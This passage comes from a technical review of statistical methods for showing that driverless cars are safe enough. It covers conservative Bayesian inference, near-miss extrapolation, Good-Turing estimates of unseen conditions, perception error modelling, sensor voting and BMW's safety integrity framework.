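A Bayesian calculation, which treats the unknown failure rate as something to which an assessor can assign probabilities, gives a similar result. Suppose that the assessor starts with no preference for any rate over another and then sees *t* hours without a failure. The probability of a further *s* hours without a failure is

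$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is 50%. To be 99% sure of 10,000 failure-free hours in service, the team would first need 990,000 in testing. The calculation assumes the assessor knows nothing about the system except its test record, which is rarely true. Engineers who have analysed the design, tested the parts and built similar systems before have other reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's argument implies that a claim of ultra-high reliability must depend partly on such reasons.

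### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can include this other evidence as a prior, a probability distribution assigned before the test to the possible failure rates, but few engineers can justify a whole distribution. They might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this level", but many distributions fit that statement. If the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on which distribution the assessor picks.

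Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice. The assessor states only what she can defend, and the method finds, among all the distributions that fit, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. In the version by Zhao, Salako and their co-authors, she gives her confidence *θ* that the car already meets an engineering goal *ε*, which is much stricter than the rate *p* she wants to claim. For a test without failures, the worst case puts all the good cars exactly at *ε* and all the bad ones just above *p*, where they are most likely to survive the test. From their theorem, the distance needed for a final confidence *c* is approximately

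$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

In their example, *p* is the American death rate, the goal is a rate 100 times lower, and *c* is 95%. The distances for 10% and 90% are published, and the others follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 476 million |
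| **50%** | 273 million |
| **90%** | 69 million |
| **95%** | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the required distance is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At about 50% the two methods agree, and below that the conservative method requires more driving. The saving comes from the prior. In the last row, the assessor is already 95% sure that the car is far safer than the claim requires and needs no further evidence, so the safety case depends mostly on the argument for the prior rather than on driving.

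Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting that argument with simulations, verification of simple backup systems that do not use machine learning, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Confidence of 90% may be reasonable for a nuclear shutdown system with many predecessors, but it is hard to justify for a car in city traffic. The assessor would have to be 90% confident that no overlooked condition raises the death rate above one hundredth of the human rate, and an open context leaves more doubt about overlooked conditions than about anything else.

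Under this formula, the required distance grows without limit as *p* approaches *ε*, and no amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than the goal. The method works much better for modest targets. For a farm vehicle with a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 miles, a goal of one in 10,000 and 90% prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 by the simple rule.

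A single failure greatly increases the mileage needed. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, with the same 90% prior, the fleet would need 3.88 billion miles. With a conventional uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, it would need 1.15 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message, one of the researchers behind the method wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand. He complained that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

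### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A team that has driven 69 million miles with one version of its software would want those miles to count as evidence when it releases the next version or moves to another city. The 2020 paper extends the method to both cases by taking into account how confident the assessor is that the new failure rate is no higher than the old one.

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the first, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed when it had no driving record. The first version needed fewer because she started with a 90% belief that it met the engineering goal, whereas she believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first.

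A longer record for the old version can even count against the new one. If the old cars have driven so far without a death that they must be extraordinarily safe, they become harder to match. The small initial doubt that the new version might be worse then matters more, because the worst case combines an almost perfect old car with a new one that just misses the target. Zhao and colleagues call such a record "too good to be true". An operator who wants to carry evidence forward therefore needs a good argument about the effect of each update as well as a long history.

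### Failures that cluster

Driving mistakes often cluster. A car that misreads wet roads may make several in one storm and none for months. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended the conservative method to an assessor who doubts that failures are independent. They found that if she starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run without failures will eventually lower it.

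A long trial without failures can eventually lower confidence in a car. Over an enormous distance, a good car with rare, isolated failures should fail at least once, whereas a bad car whose failures all come in long clusters may go just as far between clusters. If the trial continues without a failure, the bad car eventually becomes the better explanation. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, an assessor can justify more confidence after seeing a few failures than after seeing none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

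The quality of the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either allow the car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. In their synthetic example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two dangerous omissions. A coarse log would record only "four failures". Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor uses the data conservatively.

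Even with a detailed log, if the monitor brakes and no collision follows, somebody has to judge whether the car would otherwise have hit something. Analysts can reconstruct the missing outcome in simulation, but the result depends on how the simulation models other road users' reactions. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that these judgements are correct.

### Releasing cars in stages

Most developers start with a few cars and add more as the driving record grows. Peter Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping. The 2025 paper on road hazards reports that they consider the practice inevitable, because any claim of safety before release has a real chance of being wrong. Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference to put a lower bound on the probability of no failures over a limited period ahead. The operator can then keep each stage small enough for the risk to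 be tolerable.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that a car practically never has a fatal crash, and knows nothing about the rate if she is wrong. The fleet then drives *n* kilometres without a death. If *a* is the unknown probability that a bad car would have survived this far, the probability of a further *m* kilometres without a death is at least

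$$\min_{0 \le a \le 1} \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,a^{1+m/n}}{0.9 + 0.1\,a}$$

| Next stage, relative to the distance already driven | Greatest probability of a death in that stage |
|---|---|
| **One tenth as far** | 0.4% |
| **As far again** | 2.6% |
| **Ten times as far** | 7.3% |

Before the first kilometre, the greatest probability of a death in the next stage is 10%. After a clean record, the assessor can rule out the worst death rates, and the rates that remain possible are unlikely to cause a death in a short next stage. This claim is weaker than one about the car's lifetime death rate, but it may be enough for deciding whether to add 50 cars next month. It still depends on the initial 90% confidence and on the next stage resembling the last, so a clean record in the suburbs only partly supports a move to a city centre.

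### Extrapolating from near misses

Collisions are rare, but near misses are common and may help estimate how often collisions will happen. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate the frequency of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

For a car, the analyst first chooses a threat metric, which measures how close a situation came to a collision. One example is the time until impact if nobody brakes or steers. She then keeps only the situations beyond some threshold *u* and fits a curve to them. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that such a situation exceeds a still more severe level *x* approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

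$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here *σ* determines how quickly severe situations become rarer, and *ξ* determines the shape of the tail. If *ξ* is close to zero, the probability falls by the same factor with each step in severity.

In an invented example, a fleet has driven 250,000 kilometres without a collision. Severity is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is a collision, and the fleet has recorded 400 situations above 0.5, about 100 above 0.6 and about 25 above 0.7. The number falls by a factor of four at each step, so the analyst expects about 0.4 situations at 1.0 over that distance, or about one collision per 640,000 kilometres.

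The estimate is sensitive to the fitted curve because the analyst is extrapolating beyond all her data, and a small error in describing the near misses can change it thirteenfold. If the true factor is three, the fleet will have a collision every 150,000 kilometres, and if it is five, every two million.

There is some evidence that the method can work. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) compared its estimates from a 250,000-kilometre field test with crash statistics and found them reasonable. Direct counting needs millions of kilometres. However, the comparison covered only rear-end collisions.

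The choice of threat metric also affects the result. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that a metric based on the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable is more robust than one based on the collision itself. Åsljung's doctoral thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022), reached the same conclusion and proposed using near misses to monitor a fleet after release, so that the operator can react before a crash. In a simulated development project, this monitoring greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function, compared with waiting for collisions.

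A more basic difficulty is that near misses and collisions may have different causes. When a car follows another too closely, small errors produce close calls and larger ones produce crashes, so one curve can describe both. If a detector fails to recognise a person in a reflective cape, the car goes straight from normal driving to a collision, and the near misses in the log do not help predict it. The car may not even record a close call with someone it did not detect. The method is therefore more credible for errors of degree, such as braking slightly late, than for the unknown triggering conditions that worry safety engineers most.

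### Estimating how much remains unseen

A team can learn something about conditions it has never met from how often it has met the others. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

*N* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a fleet logs 400 unusual events, such as a mattress in the road or a horse at a crossing, and 20 kinds have occurred exactly once. Then about 20/400, or 5%, of the next events should be of a kind not yet in the log.

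We can see why if we imagine that each of the 400 events in turn had arrived last. An event would have been new if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 20 of the 400. A team can use this argument without listing the missing kinds or having a theory about them, so it can estimate part of what it does not know and could not otherwise measure.

Suppose the 400 events came from 400,000 kilometres of driving. A new kind of event should then appear about once every 20,000 kilometres. If the target is one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, the car must get through at least 99.5% of these new kinds without a collision, even if it handles every known kind perfectly. The estimate does not show whether the car can do this, so the team also needs evidence about how the car behaves in unfamiliar situations.

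The estimate also depends on how the team sorts events. If "animal on the road" is a single kind, a first encounter with an escaped ostrich doesn't count as new. Sorting animals as finely as by breed of dog would make nearly every animal encounter new. The events also have to be representative of future ones, and the car or a person has to notice them. A trailer that the detector classifies as open road may never enter the log, so the true share of unseen conditions may be larger than the estimate.

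### The long tail

Developers usually drive a car until something goes wrong, fix the problem and resume driving. Philip Koopman has argued that this process may never make a car safe enough if dangerous conditions have a heavy tail, meaning that much of the risk comes from very many kinds of condition that are each extremely rare. Fixing how the car handles one kind would then remove almost none of the total risk.

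In two imaginary cities, a car drives an average of 10,000 kilometres between encounters with conditions it cannot handle. The first city has ten such conditions, each occurring once per 100,000 kilometres on average. The second has 10,000, each occurring once per 100 million kilometres on average. In both cities, the team drives a million kilometres and permanently fixes the car's handling of each condition when it first appears.

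| | Ten common conditions | 10,000 rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions found and fixed** | 10 | About 100 |
| **Share of the original risk that remains** | Less than 0.01% | 99% |

The second team has fixed ten times as many problems, but its car is hardly any safer. The team would have to drive about 69 million kilometres to halve the risk. It could see this problem from the Good-Turing estimate, because about 99 of its 100 events would be the only ones of their kind.

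Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a precedent from ordinary software, a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs". Each of these causes a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average, so finding one does little for reliability.

The example assumes that each fix addresses only one condition. In practice, a team that teaches its car to avoid any solid object removes thousands of rare conditions at once, so how heavy the tail is depends on the car's design as well as the city. Koopman similarly concludes that cars should recognise when they face something new and remain safe, instead of relying on engineers to have met it first.

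### What scenario coverage leaves open

Developers can create dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track. They might vary the speed, the weather and the distance at which a pedestrian appears, and measure what share of the combinations they have tested. This usually produces difficult situations faster than driving on public roads, and much of the industry prefers it.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and their co-authors point out that full coverage by such a measure does not provide an estimate of the remaining risk. The measure records which parts of a list the team has tested, but not how often each part occurs on the road or how often the car fails there. It also doesn't give a good rule for when to stop testing, because the list depends on arbitrary choices. For example, if speed is divided into steps of 5 km/h instead of 10, the same tests cover a smaller share of the list.

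They propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual operation. If the scenarios fall into groups, this is

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

where *w*ᵢ is the share of group *i* in operation and *θ*ᵢ is the car's failure probability within it. As in the day-and-night example, the weights correct for a test programme that concentrates on some groups, provided that the team knows the shares and samples fairly within each. Suppose that the car fails in 1% of sudden pedestrian crossings and 0.001% of everything else, and that such crossings make up one scenario in 1,000. The overall rate is then about 0.002%, with half of it from the crossings.

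Scenarios outside the list form a separate group. If they make up 0.1% of operation and the team knows nothing about how the car handles them, the only safe upper bound on their contribution is also 0.1%, which is 50 times the rate from all the known groups combined.

The paper compares targeted scenario testing with ordinary driving in simple models and finds that neither is always better. Targeted scenarios may expose more faults, but ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that most often cause failures. Simulated scenarios add further uncertainty because developers have no rigorous way to measure the risk created by differences between the simulator and the road. The models are proofs of concept, and most statistical work on driverless cars still concerns distance driven.

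### Partition-based models for machine learning

The same weighted sum can be applied inside a learned component. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from operation. They combine the operational profile (the distribution of inputs in operation) with evidence of robustness to small changes in the input.

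Ordinary test accuracy treats each image as a single point. This model scores each small region of the input space by how often the component will encounter it and what proportion of the inputs in it the classifier gets wrong. If a detector correctly labels a photograph of a cyclist but fails on 3% of slightly altered versions, an ordinary test counts a success, while the model records a 3% failure rate for that region.

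Dong and colleagues consider the proportion more useful than the usual test of whether any altered version can fool the network, because one almost always can and every practical application tolerates some risk. They tried the approach on benchmark datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The approach uses more of the information in each test image than a count of errors does. But like the safety contract, it depends on the distribution of inputs, which nobody fully knows for city traffic.

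## What experiments show about imperfect sensing

To estimate how often a car will hit someone, developers need to know how often its sensors and perception software make a dangerous mistake. Experiments usually measure something easier, such as the share of objects a detector finds in a set of images. Most missed objects never lead to a collision, because they are far from the car's path or the car detects them a moment later. The dangerous misses tend to last for many images in a row, and sometimes one condition causes several sensors to fail at once.

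### From the sensor to the collision

In a hypothetical example, a driverless car waits on a wet evening to turn left across the path of an oncoming black car. Its camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree field of view, so at 100 metres the black car is about 33 pixels wide. A 120-degree lens would capture more of the junction but leave about half as many pixels for the black car. Raindrops on the lens and glare from the wet road add noise.

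Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Glossy black paint returns a weak signal because it absorbs some of the light and reflects much of the rest away from the sensor. Rain weakens the pulses further and causes false reflections. Radar works much better in rain and fog and measures speed directly, but it locates objects less precisely. A radar that can separate only objects at least two degrees apart will merge two cars side by side at 100 metres into one unless they are at least 3.5 metres apart. None of the three sensors reliably detects a car hidden behind a bus.

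The perception model detects the black car with a confidence of 0.4 and discards the detection because the threshold is 0.5. The tracker links detections over time and can bridge a short gap by predicting the movement of a car it was already tracking, but it has no record of this one. Even after the first good detection, it waits for a few more images to guard against phantom objects. The planner therefore receives data showing an empty lane and starts the turn. The cars collide only if the other driver cannot stop.

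*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a kind of measurement. Engineers who measure a physical quantity never know its true value, so they estimate their uncertainty by identifying everything that could distort the result. The paper lists seven such factors for a machine-learning system.

| Factor | How it might affect the black car |
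|---|---|
| **Definition of the concept** | Developers disagree about whether a car on a trailer is a "car". |
| **Coverage of situations in development** | The training set contains few black cars in the rain. |
| **The situation itself** | The car is far away and partly behind a bus. |
| **Sensor properties** | The paint returns little laser light. |
| **Labelling** | People overlooked similar cars in the training images. |
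| **The trained model** | Nobody knows which features the network relies on. |
| **Differences in operation** | A sensor has slipped out of alignment since the tests. |

The position paper recommends assessing the situation, the sensors, the model and the differences in operation both during development and while the car is driving. It contains no experiments and leaves open how to measure the combined effect of the seven factors.

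### Which errors matter

A perception error causes a collision only if the traffic situation makes it dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, gives two examples. Failing to detect the car ahead may have no consequences if that car is pulling away. Braking for an object that does not exist is dangerous if another car is following closely.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how many errors matter by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at a steady speed, the required deceleration is

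$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

where Δ*v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, *R* is the distance and *t* is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If the car is closing at 8 metres per second, it needs 1.8 m/s² at a distance of 20 metres, which is gentle braking. At 10 metres it needs 4.2 m/s², just above the 4 m/s² at which they class a missed object as critical.

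Researchers ran three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of recorded drives, and compared the results with annotations of the objects present. They counted each object affected as one error, however many images the error lasted. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds. The ranking of the systems depended on the measure, as the results for cars in nuScenes show.

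| System | Missed cars | Phantom cars | Speed lost by braking for phantoms, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AB3DMOT** | 3,252 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| **CenterPoint** | 3,554 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| **BEVFusion** | 3,865 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have slowed the car less because they were less persistent. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with a camera, produced by far the fewest phantoms and missed the most cars.

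Even the errors classed as critical were mostly harmless. The calculation ignores lanes, so it includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road, and about 90% of the critical misses for cars in nuScenes were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. Recorded drives also cannot show how that car would have reacted to an error, or how other drivers would have responded. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores to find errors worth investigating, not to certify safety.

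### How long an error lasts

Suppose two detectors each process ten images a second and find a pedestrian in 90% of them. The first misses the pedestrian only in single images, so a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres before the next image. The second works for 18 seconds and then fails for two, during which the car travels about 28 metres.

In *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), researchers calculate the probability of a collision as

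$$P_c = (1 - P_d)^m$$

where *P*_d is the detection rate per image and *m* is the number of images the car processes before it is too late to stop. This treats the images as independent. With a 90% detection rate and ten images, it gives one collision in ten billion encounters. For the detector that fails two seconds at a time, the chance that all ten images fall within a gap is about one in 18.

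In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers simulated a car following another vehicle and varied both the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much greater effect, and a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

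*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers made the vehicle ahead temporarily disappear from the car's perception. In motorway traffic, disappearances longer than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The vehicle had reappeared before these collisions, but the controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. Stop-and-go traffic led to fewer collisions, but the distance to the vehicle ahead fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

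Since the researchers caused these gaps deliberately, the 27.3% is the risk once a gap has occurred. Estimating the risk on the road would also require knowing how often gaps of that length occur without an attack. The experiment does show that the controller failed to keep the missing vehicle in memory, a weakness that better sensors alone would not remove.

### From a crash target to a test of the detector

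Developers usually set safety targets for the whole car, such as a maximum number of crashes, and test the detector on images. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two by pairing each dangerous driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. The probability of a crash from one such pair is the product of three factors:

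$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario, errors})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The middle factor depends on the detector and varies with rain, light and the appearance of objects, so Salay and colleagues estimate it separately for each condition and weight the results by how common the conditions are.

In the left-turn example, suppose that one turn in 20 has an oncoming car that is too close to stop. For simplicity, assume that failing to detect such a car for long enough always causes a crash.

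| Condition | Share of these turns | Probability of missing the car for long enough | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 89% | 1 in 10 million | 0.09 per million |
| **Rain** | 10% | 1 in a million | 0.1 per million |
| **Poorly reflecting car** | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 per million |

Together these come to about 10.2 per million, or one crash in two million left turns. Poorly reflecting cars account for 98% of the crashes but only 1% of the dangerous turns, so halving the errors in the other two conditions would prevent almost no crashes.

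The condition also determines how to estimate the chance of a long miss from the error rate in single images. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors due to rain may be independent from one image to the next, because the drops move. A car's paint stays the same, so an error it causes will recur in every image.

Some crashes will not match any pair on the list. To limit their number, Salay and colleagues suggest using the American road safety regulator's list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The other 0.6% would be the remainder. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human crashes also apply to driverless cars. A driverless car may crash in situations that people handle easily, in which case the remainder would be larger than 0.6%.

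### Bad weather

Some systems estimate their own risk while driving. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the frequency of a threat, such as an obstacle in the road, by the probability that each safeguard will fail. In its example, automatic emergency braking becomes less likely to work as rain increases, and it does not work if the radar fails. Over 600 runs in the driving simulator CARLA, the estimated risk correlated strongly with collisions.

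This is useful evidence that a car can recognise when its situation has become more dangerous. But simulated rain affects the sensors only in the ways its programmers have included. If real spray from a lorry also covers the camera with dirt, a simulator that does not model dirt will not show how this affects detection, so tests on a real road or track have to measure it.

### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

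Developers can check a detector's calibration by grouping its test detections by confidence score and counting the correct ones in each group, but the average may hide serious miscalibration in some conditions. Suppose 1,000 detections have a score of 0.8, 900 of them in dry weather and 100 in rain. If 756 of the dry-weather detections and 44 of those in rain are correct, the total is 800, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated at that score. In rain, however, only 44% of these detections are correct. The check also omits missed pedestrians, because the detector scores only what it detects.

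*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) describes a simulated driver trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. With unreliable perception, the driver generally learned to drive defensively. When it also received information about how uncertain its perception was at each moment, it adapted better to changing situations.

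The uncertainty signal in this experiment was perfect by design. The result shows that an accurate signal is useful, but not whether a real network can produce one or what a driver does with a signal that is confidently wrong. The second question matters because some safety methods depend on the signal. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) covers an extension of the formal driving rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under this extension, a car may take only actions that are safe in every version of the scene it considers possible. The confidence that the true scene is among those versions then gives a minimum probability that the action is safe, which will be too high if the confidence is too high.

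### Inputs unlike the test set

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a model of an unmanned aircraft that taxies along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. The model continually calculates the probability that the true distance is under two metres. It includes an out-of-distribution detector, and when this flags an image as unfamiliar, the model no longer relies on that image as evidence of the aircraft's position.

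The experiment tested the model in a flight simulator under clear and overcast skies, between 7.30 am and 2 pm. The data used to build the model came from the same collection of simulated environments as the data used to train and test the network. The experiment shows how to carry a component's uncertainty through to the whole system, but not what would happen at night, in snow or on a runway with unfamiliar markings.

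Adding night and snow to the tests would fill those gaps, but the tests still would not measure the response to conditions nobody thought to include.

False alarms also limit what such a detector can do. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. In a million images, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 50,000, so only one alarm in 527 would be correct. A car that slowed down at every alarm would be almost unusable. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar images.

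### Three sensors and two votes

Engineers can reduce the effect of individual errors by combining different sensors. In two-out-of-three voting, the car brakes if at least two of its camera, radar and lidar detect an obstacle. One faulty sensor can then neither prevent the car from braking nor make it brake for nothing. If the sensors miss an obstacle with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and their errors are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is

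$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$$

Suppose each sensor misses 0.2% of obstacles, or 2,000 in a million. The combined system misses only 12 in a million.

Now suppose the misses are concentrated in fog, which is present in 1% of encounters. Each affected sensor misses 10% of obstacles in fog and about 0.1% the rest of the time, so its overall miss rate is still 0.2%. Even if the errors are independent within fog and outside it, the combined system does much worse.

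| Relationship between the errors | Misses per sensor, per million | Misses of the combined system, per million |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 2,000 | 12 |
| **Fog affects camera and lidar** | 2,000 | 109 |
| **Fog affects all three** | 2,000 | 283 |
| **All three always fail together** | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The second row is the most realistic for fog, because fog affects radar less than the other sensors. But if only the radar detects the obstacle, the other sensors outvote it. Testing each sensor separately would give the same results in every row, so it cannot show which row applies.

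Software components can also share causes of failure. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor that predicts collisions using information from the car's planner. Collisions with objects the planner had missed were harder, though not impossible, to predict at a low false-alarm rate. Hartsell and colleagues explicitly assume in their risk formula that no two safeguards share a cause of failure. Heavy rain that weakens both the main detector and the emergency brakes would violate that assumption, unless the formula accounts for the rain's effect on both.

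### BMW's framework

BMW faced this problem with the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away but must take over on request. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method used in the system's development and approval. They caution that their examples sacrifice realism for clarity, particularly in the numbers, so the figures below illustrate the method, not the system's actual safety.

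In one example, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours of driving, and a collision would be fatal one time in ten. If the developers allow one fatal crash from this cause per billion hours, the system can fail in at most one encounter in two million. Showing this by testing the complete car would take about two million staged encounters without a failure.

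Werling and colleagues instead test each sensor separately and calculate the result of the vote. In a sample of 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. To allow for the small sample, the method adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{misses} + 1}{\text{encounters} + 2}$$

This gives miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, which the voting formula combines into about 11 misses per million encounters. A test of the complete system would need roughly 100,000 failure-free encounters to support the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. The reduction is larger for stricter targets. By the same formulas, about 2,450 failure-free encounters for each sensor would support a miss rate of one in two million, which cuts the data needed more than 800-fold.

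This saving in test data depends entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose each sensor misses 0.2% of obstacles and just 1% of those misses affect all three at once. That adds 20 failures per million, raising the total from 12 to about 32. Such a shared failure would occur once in 50,000 encounters, so a test with 1,000 encounters would almost certainly not include one. To rule it out from test results alone, developers would need nearly as much data as the method was supposed to save. A test of the complete car is expensive, but it includes every shared cause present in the test conditions, even those nobody has identified.

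Werling and colleagues do not assume independence throughout. They note that radar and lidar may both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, and that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance. They represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities influence others, with a probability distribution for each. The developers estimate each sensor's performance separately for the relevant conditions, and train the three perception systems on independent data. They also exclude some conditions altogether, so the traffic-jam system in the example does not operate in rain.

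A computer then simulates many encounters by drawing random values from this network. The developers record how far away each sensor detects the obstacle, because a late detection can still make a collision less severe. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², and its sensors detect the obstacle at 40, 25 and 12 metres. The second vote arrives at 25 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 24 km/h. A pass-or-fail test would count this the same as a collision at full speed.

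In the example with the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters produce severe or fatal injuries at more than seven times the rate allowed for all scenarios combined. Further analysis shows that the car's speed contributes most to the risk. The developers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which avoids lowering its speed everywhere.

The developers run experiments on a test track to decide which conditions belong in the network. Another example, with artificial data, shows how easily they can miss one. A team makes 100 test runs, changing one factor at a time from a low-speed baseline, and finds that the angle of the obstructing vehicle has no clear effect on detection. It then makes 96 runs covering every combination of four factors and finds that the angle matters a great deal at high speed. The first series could not have revealed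 this because the angle had no effect at all at low speed.

Even the better design tests only factors that the experts have listed. If an unlisted condition blinds two sensors at once, neither the network nor the track tests include it, so the simulated risk leaves it out. Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazardous scenarios, and they rely on monitoring after release to find the missing ones. They report that the Personal Pilot L3 is operating within expected norms but publish no figures.

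## Putting a number on confidence

A team that has tested a detector usually has a measured success rate and a list of doubts about the measurement, for example that some labels may be wrong. Most safety cases report the two separately. Some researchers combine them in one figure, so that doubt about the test data lowers the confidence the test result can support. Burton, Herd and their co-authors do this with subjective logic, a method for calculating with uncertain beliefs, which Audun Jøsang described in a 2016 book.

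### From test results to an opinion

Subjective logic represents a belief about a claim as an opinion, which has four parts:

- Belief, *b*, is the weight of evidence for the claim.
- Disbelief, *d*, is the weight of evidence against it.
- Uncertainty, *u*, is the weight that supports neither side. These three add up to one.
- The base rate, *a*, is the probability that someone would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5.

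Herd and Burton calculate an opinion from *r* successes and *s* failures:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

*W* is a fixed weight, usually 2. With no test results, *u* is one, and it shrinks as results come in.

Suppose a detector finds 18 of 20 pedestrians. Belief is then 18/22, or 0.818, while disbelief and uncertainty are both 2/22, or 0.091. The expected success rate is *b* + *au* = 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.091, or about 86.4%. This is a little below the measured 90% because half of the uncertainty counts as failure.

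Every such opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is after the test. Its parameters are *α* = *r* + *aW* and *β* = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*, which here equal 19 and 3. About 95% of the area under this curve lies between success rates of 70% and 97%. If the detector had found 1,800 of 2,000 pedestrians, the 95% range would be 88.6% to 91.2%.

Up to this point, subjective logic is ordinary Bayesian statistics in a different notation. The expected value includes the same small-sample correction that BMW's engineers make by adding one miss and two encounters. The notation becomes useful when the team also doubts its data.

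### Passing on doubt about the data

Trust discounting combines an opinion about the detector with a second opinion about how far to trust the test. If *b*ₜ, *d*ₜ and *u*ₜ are belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the test's trustworthiness, the discounted opinion is

$$b' = b_t\,b, \qquad d' = b_t\,d, \qquad u' = d_t + u_t + b_t\,u$$

Disbelief in the test becomes uncertainty about the detector. This makes sense because someone who learns that the test images were useless knows less about the detector than she thought, but has no reason to think it is bad.

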